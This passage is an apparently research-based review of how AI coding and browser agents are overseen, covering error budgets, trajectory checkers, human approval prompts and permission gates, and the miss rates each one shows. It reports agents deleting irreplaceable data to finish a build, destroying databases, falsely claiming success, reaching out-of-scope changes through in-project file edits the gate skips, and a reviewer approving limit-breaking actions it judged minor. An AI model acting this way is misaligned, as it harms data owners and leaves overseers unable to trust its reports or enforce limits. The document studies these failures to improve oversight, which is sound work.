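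A team that sets a maximum miss rate is also deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra harmful action it stops. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a team that insists on a miss rate of at most 7%, and so uses Anthropic's quick filter alone, accepts about 780 extra false alarms for each extra harmful action stopped. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it accepts about 7,800. A team may be willing to do that to protect irreplaceable data, but it should work out the figure before committing to the limit.

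The team also has to decide what the ceiling is a percentage of. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that operate phones. The user chooses a harm budget, a model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke, and the system uses labelled examples to find the highest risk cutoff that fits the budget. With 999 examples and a budget of 1%, that cutoff would have let no more than nine harmful actions run. On average, the gate will then stay within budget, provided new actions resemble the examples.

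This budget caps the number of harmful actions executed as a share of all proposed actions. If only one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that allows everything meets a 1% budget. Meeting a budget also does not guarantee a lower harm rate than that of an ungated agent. On 150 high-risk tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, an ungated phone agent. However, CORA handled 80% of the tasks correctly and AutoGLM only 44%.

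A single limit on the error rate across all actions can also hide errors concentrated in the few that matter most. If payments make up 1% of an agent's actions, the agent could send every payment to the wrong account and still meet an overall limit of 1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets separate limits for the parts of a tool call, so that low risk in the text of a message can't hide high risk in the recipient of a payment.

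Showing that a checker stays under its error ceiling takes a lot of data. Gao shows that certifying a 5% ceiling on false alarms with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent safe cases. The same formula applies to misses, with harmful cases in place of safe ones, so Anthropic's 52 harmful actions would be too few to certify a 5% ceiling on misses. A 0.1% ceiling on either error would require about 3,000 cases. Conditions can also change between calibration and use. When Gao set two monitors to a 10% false-alarm limit, they raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases.

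A team may prefer to ban some actions outright. Anthropic's gate now has "hard denies", such as a rule against sending code or secrets to outside services, which it is designed never to waive. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. With a ban, the team doesn't have to estimate how likely or how bad an error would be, though the gate still has to identify which actions are banned.

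To limit extreme losses, a team can cap the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. For the two policies with equal average losses, the worst 1% is ten runs, and the average loss in those runs is 10 units under the first policy and 100 under the second. A cap of 50 units would rule out the second policy.

A team can also minimize cost while setting a ceiling on risk. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a required success rate and, where failures differ greatly in severity, also keeps CVaR or the probability of a severe event below a cap. When no available policy meets all the limits, the team has to relax one, improve its checks or give the agent less to do.

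## Controlled tests: finding errors in the record of a run

The usefulness of an undo depends on d, the probability that somebody notices an error in time. Controlled tests can measure how hard errors are to find, but they can't measure d for a particular team. Researchers collect the records of finished runs, mark the errors by hand, and count how many the agent, another model or a person finds.

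### Marking the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues did this for 2,518 runs: 1,851 general tasks in a computer terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, defined strictly as a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available, and led away from a solution. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. A third annotator settled disagreements. This agreement is good enough to grade a checker, though the annotators sometimes picked different steps. For the science runs, the annotation screen showed a language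 model's suggestions, which may have pushed both annotators toward the same answer.

In 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single first mistake. The figures below on recovery and noticing come from the 1,122 runs that had one.

### What happens after a mistake

The agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of those runs, but agents recovered in 72% of software runs and only 19% of terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. A failing software test exposes the error and a passing one confirms the repair, while terminal tasks seldom provide such clear signals. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

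In 38.5% of the runs, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to a language model that read it. When no error message appeared, the agent caught its own mistake in only about one run in seven. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed the mistake recovered at most two percentage points more often than agents that didn't.

An agent can recognize that something is wrong and still fix the wrong thing. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 terminal runs and found that once a run could no longer succeed, agents spent 39% of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Some of that difference may reflect easier tasks, on which the right response is more obvious.

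Mistakes also cluster. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct step. In the terminal runs, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. If errors were independent, as the four-parameter model assumes, the error rate would be the same after a wrong step as after a correct one, at about 4% in the software runs and 11% in the terminal runs.

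A hard task can produce many separate errors close together, so one error need not have caused the next in every case. But a language model classified 58% of the errors in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third. It classified the rest as following from earlier errors.

About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct. An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how this can happen. An agent's command to enter a code repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and took a series of reasonable steps that built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came 21 steps later, when the version-control program could not save the work.

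Half of the failed runs in that study had gone decisively wrong by step 7 and were unrecoverable by about step 12, but showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16. The two studies used the same terminal benchmark and many of the same models, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### Solved runs with permanent damage

A benchmark usually scores a run by checking for the result the task requested. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project. The agent deleted the largest directory it could find, finished the build and passed. By their account, the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion lost weeks of computation. The test didn't check that directory, so the deletion didn't affect the score.

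A separate safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, most often overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13). None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3% of cases. A search for dangerous-looking command text would have missed 77% of them. The annotators themselves labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, which makes sense because they defined mistakes in terms of progress on the task, and a deletion that frees space the agent needs counts as progress.

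One language model flagged 3 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3%) as containing an irreversible, destructive action, and another flagged 14 (1.2%). Either rate would matter to a team whose data is irreplaceable, but an estimate that varies almost fivefold with the choice of judge is a weak basis for setting an error budget.

### Can a model find the mistake?

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested whether six models could identify the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, at 32.3%. Accepting any answer within three steps of the right one raised the best scores to 49% and 54%. The models did better on science runs, with a top score of 63%, but there were only 38 failed science runs, and they averaged only 12 steps. Newer models have since replaced most of the six and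 may do better.

Deciding only whether a run contains a mistake looks much easier. The best models reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 70% on software and 88% on terminal runs. But three-quarters of the terminal runs in TRAVERSE contain a mistake, so a checker that flagged every single run would score 86%. On software runs it would score 68%. The miss and false-alarm rates, which follow from the published precision and recall, are more informative:

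| Judge | Runs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 18% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 68% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal | 2% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 8% | 51% |

A team screening software runs with GPT-5.5 would have to reread more than half of the good ones, and one using Claude Opus 4.6 would miss two-thirds of the bad ones. Models seem better at classifying the failure in a run already known to have failed than at detecting which runs failed. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a model's labels for the type of failure agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.84, although on only 40 runs.

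Judges can also do well when they have explicit rules to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure and planted single faults in copies of correct runs, such as a refund paid without the required eligibility check. Four categories of fault left the final reply unchanged. A fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in these categories, but it had no way to detect them and flagged the correct originals just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

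The runs at this support desk were about six steps long, with a rule for most steps, so the result doesn't contradict the poor scores on TRAVERSE. The planted faults also included four invented promises to customers, and even in these short runs the judge almost never flagged three of them.

### A small trained checker

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own checker, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first trained it to imitate written analyses that reached the right verdict on every step, then used reinforcement learning to reward its own analyses when their verdicts matched the annotators'.

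Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage the checker from calling every step correct. A checker that did so would recognize 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the wrong ones, and averaging the two shares would give it half the full score. The researchers multiplied the shares, so a checker that calls every step correct, or every step wrong, earns nothing for judging the steps of a failed run. They report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, including on science runs, which it had not trained on.

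Scout can also score several finished attempts at the same task, and the team keeps the one with the highest score. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench (biology). The gain on Terminal-Bench is the largest, but that benchmark has only 89 tasks, so it amounts to seven or eight more solved. On SWE-bench Verified, another agent scored 76.8% on single attempts, the best result for any single agent, so Scout's advantage there is 1.2 points.

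If an agent attempts the cleanup five times on the group's live storage, all five sets of deletions have happened by the time Scout compares the runs, and choosing the best one doesn't undo the others. The method is safe only if each attempt works on its own copy and the team applies just the chosen result. Even then, the chosen run may have destroyed something, because Scout was trained on labels that marked more than half of the unsafe actions as correct. A team would need a separate check for side effects.

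Rahman and colleagues suggest that a checker like Scout could also interrupt a run before an error spreads, but they tested Scout only on finished runs. Zhao and colleagues tested a live monitor by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the steps so far and asking whether the run was already unrecoverable. It caught 18% of unrecoverable runs when it had only the task's name and 29% when it also had the requirements. It rarely raised a false alarm early in a successful run, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failing runs while they could still recover.

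### Where errors enter and which controls reach them

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, mostly answering questions. A language model annotated the runs, and no person repeated the annotation. For 88 of the runs, however, Wang and colleagues could compare the results with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake. The model's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. In 37 runs, the model placed the mistake earlier than the human label did, usually because a plan already contained the false assumption that an agent later acted on.

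In those 88 runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, an agent assigned to verify gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Because the study covered only failed runs, it left out most of the cases in which a response worked. Zhao and colleagues included successful runs and found that 71% of them had recovered from at least one error.

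Wang and colleagues also estimated which controls could have seen each error and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
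| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the task description, and the agent would have repeated it. These are judgments based on old records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The TRAVERSE results are a reason to discount the 74%, because a judge can overlook an error even when it has the evidence. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or outside system, so the study offers little guidance on errors whose effects have already spread.

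### What people miss in step-by-step logs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its work through a standard log of steps, summaries and screenshots. One of nine finished pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent had guessed the youth price after failing to find it, and only three participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the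 cart held only two.

The second study tried three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants saw an answer and decided whether it was correct:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

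People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The flowchart encourages this mistake, because a series of steps can look reasonable even when the agent carried out one of them badly. But each summary was paired with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the standard log and half with the new interface. They were right 35 times out of 48 with the standard log and 37 times with the new interface. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one, so the improvement came from two fewer false alarms. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271. But when they accepted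 a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher with the new interface, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

The checklist probably contributed, because the researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks raised confidence. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a real gain or loss in accuracy, but it shows that people can like an interface and feel more confident without catching more errors.

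### Making errors visible

Feedback from the environment is the most efficient improvement, because both the agent and the people watching can use it. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder could have noticed its mistake if the terminal had displayed the current folder after each command. Likewise, the shared storage could display the number of files removed and the names of their owners after every deletion, since a message such as "41 files, 38 owned by another user" is hard to overlook.

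An observer who doesn't depend on the agent's account can catch errors the agent doesn't report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs with the databases the agents were supposed to have changed. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they falsely claimed success 45% and 47% of the time, respectively. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the figure was 3%. Advani cautions that one setting with a second observer isn't enough to show that the observer caused the difference.

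Agents also make false claims about results that are plain to see. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra operate robot arms, and scored success independently of the agents' claims. The agents frequently declared success despite observable failures, and checking individual actions did not guarantee that the whole task was complete. But an independent observer helps little if it trusts what the agent says. Advani's model judges read the conversations and tended to take confident language as evidence of success. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would have told them apart about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

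A check can avoid relying on words by reading the result back through a separate path. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents set up the software behind published research on a fresh machine. A hidden program then reruns the specified experiment and looks for the required output, so an agent can't pass just by showing that the software starts. Opening the cart would have been enough to check the pizza order. For the storage cleanup, a script with its own read-only account could compare the folders with the previous night's backup and list every missing file.

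A log should record effects as well as commands. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 actions but only two changes to the outside world, the new name and the misdirected message. A reviewer would find the problem much more easily in a list of those two effects than among 98 commands.

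Such a log should also show which component produced each result. In 25 of the 184 failed runs in one public collection, a content filter stopped the system and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinating one.

### From benchmarks to live use

As with Anthropic's gate, most flags would be mistaken if errors were rare. If one software run in 20 contained a mistake, instead of about half as in TRAVERSE, 93% of GPT-5.5's flags would be false alarms at the same error rates. Mohammadi points out that even a checker with no false alarms in 100 correct runs could have a true false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which would make almost half of its flags wrong if one run in 20 were faulty.

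The people in these studies also knew that they were looking for errors, and had little else to do. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they wouldn't check so carefully in everyday work. Their catch rate of about half is therefore probably higher than a busy user's would be, though someone who knows the data well might do better than someone new to it who is judging an assigned question.

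Benchmarks of finished runs also can't measure how long people take to notice an error after the run ends. An error that becomes visible in the log at step 16 can still go unnoticed if nobody opens the log. The owner of the missing measurements, for example, finds out only in week six. A team could estimate this delay by planting harmless errors in its own system, such as moving a few spare files to the wrong folder, and recording how long people take to report them.

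## Controlled tests: stopping a bad action before it runs

Makers of coding agents have tried two ways of checking an action before it runs. In one, a person reads each proposed action and clicks "approve" or "deny". In the other, a language model makes that decision.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026, and 97% by its count in August. The usual worry is approval fatigue, the inattention that sets in after too many prompts.

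A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.9% of all proposed actions. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents and 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests they read plans more carefully, although they also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted.

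Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do it than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The sample came from social media and a paid panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

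Approval prompts make careful review difficult. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of them show only a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For instance, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code that script contains.

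Many tools also offer to remember an approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have approved only because they were tired of being asked.

### Anthropic's gate, step by step

Anthropic calls its gate auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A proposed action passes through up to four steps:

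1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, unless a rule is so broad that it would permit almost any code.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit files in the project folder without a check, because developers can review those changes through version control.
3. **Quick filter.** A language model examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt.
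4. **Reasoned second look.** If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same input again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could lead the model to a bad decision, and the output of the agent's tools, which could contain planted instructions. The model compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user authorizes it.

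| | False alarms (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it can't add a false alarm or prevent a miss. The direction of the trade-off is therefore certain, but its size is not. The 17% miss rate is nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, compared with about 2% to 18% for the filter alone. The false-alarm rate is much more precise, at 0.3% to 0.5%, because it was measured on 10,000 calls.

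The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a gate to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate's model correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but no version's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A variant given only the agent's commands missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

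### Making a false alarm cheap

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue", and it means a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

These limits help explain why the gate needs the second look. False alarms would use up the 20 blocks after about 235 good actions with the quick filter alone, but only after about 5,000 with both stages.

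If false alarms were independent, the chance of getting three in a row would be about one in 16 million for any three good actions. In practice they are probably linked, because a task that requires one unusual command often requires several. When the agent does stop to ask, the most likely reason is that the gate keeps rejecting something the task seems to need. That is a good time to involve a person, whether or not those rejections are correct.

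### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. To do anything else, it has to request permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides on these requests in the user's place. They illustrate its work with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

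| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. Turan argues for fewer prompts because a reviewer can read each of five requests but will approve the three-hundredth out of habit. Fewer prompts also have a disadvantage. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. A user who gets three questions in 10,000 actions has time to think about each, but may have little idea of what the agent has been doing.

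In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, for a miss rate of 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only an approximate false-alarm rate, because users approve some things they shouldn't. OpenAI doesn't report how many synthetic cases it used, so the miss rate has no confidence interval.

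Neither product checks every action. If the research group's shared storage were inside the folder that Codex may edit, the agent could delete the colleague's measurements without review. Anthropic's exemption for edits inside the project leaves a similar gap.

### People and a gate on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gave people and its gate the same dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the gate blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of the table follows:

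| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 5% of the commands that the gate allowed, compared with 15% of those that the gate blocked. If they had reviewed everything the gate allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through that many prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, fatigue accounts for only a small part of their failures.

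The setting probably accounts for more. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer who sees a command aimed at the company's live database has more reason to read it. The planted commands may also have been easy for the gate to catch. They replaced the text of an ordinary prompt and were clearly dangerous, so the gate seldom had to judge whether the user had consented, which was its main weakness in March. Anthropic also ran the study and published it while announcing that the gate would become the default.

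A more basic limitation is that the experiment didn't compare false alarm rates. Every planted command was dangerous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March comes from an earlier version of the gate and a different set of actions, and there is no equivalent figure for the testers.

An independent experiment found a much smaller difference between people and an automatic reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published differences between groups imply that people who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreach, while the automatic reviewer blocked about 54%. With so few participants, this gap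 could be due to chance.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 decisions to make, they had just practiced on examples, and the prompts described each action's consequences in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so staying attentive was worthwhile. Anthropic's result is good evidence that its gate is better than inattentive clicking, but little evidence of how it compares with careful review. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

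### When nobody states the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's gate on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they could cover, and whether those items belong to a test system or a live one. One request names the exact job to cancel, while another mentions only that some stale jobs "could use attention". A fixed rule based on the ticket number, owner and system determines which items the agent may change, and similar items that it must leave alone sit next to them.

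The agent attempted 253 changes. A language model labeled each one as permitted or out of scope, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The gate let through 115 of the 142 out-of-scope changes (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones (20%).

The gate missed some bad actions because it doesn't examine edits to files inside the project folder. The agent made such an edit in 93 cases, and 51 of those edits were out of scope. Often the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, so it changed the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. It wasn't trying to avoid the gate. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but it protects less when the folder holds a system's live records.

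The gate did little better on the 160 changes it examined. It blocked 27 of 91 out-of-scope changes (30%) and 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%), so a block was not evidence that a change was out of scope. The agent completed 33% of the tasks safely with the gate on and 30% without it.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code:

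| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Here too, none of the gates was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. But the counts are small, and the 95% interval for Claude Code is wide, from about 35% to 72%. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the gate missed 10 on the first repeat and 16 on the second.

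The table is also a poor way to rank the gates, because each one judged a different agent's proposals. Codex's agent proposed more than three times as many out-of-scope actions as Claude Code's. In the end, 54 of Codex's 128 tasks included an out-of-scope change, compared with 24 for Qwen Code and 13 for Claude Code. Those totals depend on how many out-of-scope actions each agent proposed as well as on the gate's accuracy.

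### Why the miss rates differ

| Test | Bad actions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real ones that somebody noticed | 17% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | About 0.9% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands, clearly dangerous | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, examined changes only | 91 that broke a fixed rule | 70% | 32% |
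| Yang and colleagues, three products | 143 that broke a fixed rule | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |

The gap comes mainly from what counts as a bad action. Ji and colleagues say they labelled actions by mechanically applying the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues checked this and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked for stale files from a range of tickets to be deleted, without saying whose files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the gate approved deleting someone else's.

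Any reviewer would have had to guess that limit or ask about it. The benchmark is still a fair test of Anthropic's gate by Anthropic's own standard, which treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized, but it doesn't test well whether a gate can enforce stated limits.

The permitted actions differ too. In AmPermBench they are deletions, cancellations and restarts, with forbidden items close by. Most of the 10,000 calls from Anthropic's employees were presumably routine, which would explain much of the difference between their false-alarm rate of 0.4% and AmPermBench's rate of more than 30%.

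A gate's miss rate therefore depends on the mix of bad actions it checks. Suppose it misses 11% of clearly dangerous actions and 70% of those that break an unstated limit. It will miss about 17% overall if one bad action in ten breaks an unstated limit, and about 40% if half do. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%. To know its own miss rate, a team would first have to find out how often its users leave limits unstated.

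### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing rule, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to the same gates:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
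|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter gate misses fewer bad actions but raises more false alarms, as the cost threshold in the theory section assumes. Stating the scope reduced both misses and false alarms, because it gave the gates information they previously had to infer. Only the fall in Codex's false alarms was small enough that it might be due to chance.

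Stronger models did not consistently reduce misses. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134. OpenAI found in its own tests that more powerful models were better reviewers, so the lack of improvement here may be specific to requests that leave out the deciding rule.

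More information about the files and jobs didn't help much either, until the scope was explicit. To separate the effects of information and scope, Yang and colleagues ran nine models through the same checking procedure. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions without the agent's tool output and 62% with it. When the scope was stated, they missed 9% without the output and 2% with it. Information that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, is useful to the gate only if the scope it is given excludes colleagues' files.

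A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a gate that can't read the agent's earlier queries can't tell whose job it is. Even when the scope was stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the tool output and 4% with it. Anthropic's decision to withhold that output makes such misses more likely. By August, the company had begun to supply selected facts separately, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes.

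Some of Codex's remaining misses occurred because it weighed harm against permission. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. This makes sense if the goal is to minimize expected harm, but the owner of the files might object to a gate that overrides a stated limit whenever it rates the damage as minor.

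Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the gates. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with it stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks incomplete for other reasons.

These results show what perfect scope statements can do, because Yang and colleagues derived each statement from the answer key. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements, or whether users would write good ones. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that users would. One group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most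 of the overreach when prompted. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who had set no rules.

Yan's rules covered broad kinds of action and could not specify whose files or which folder, so they don't test scope statements directly. A group can also write such limits once instead of relying on each user to state them. For the shared storage, it might state that the agent may delete only files in the requesting member's own folders, and never raw data. This rule would have protected the colleague's measurements without anyone foreseeing the request.

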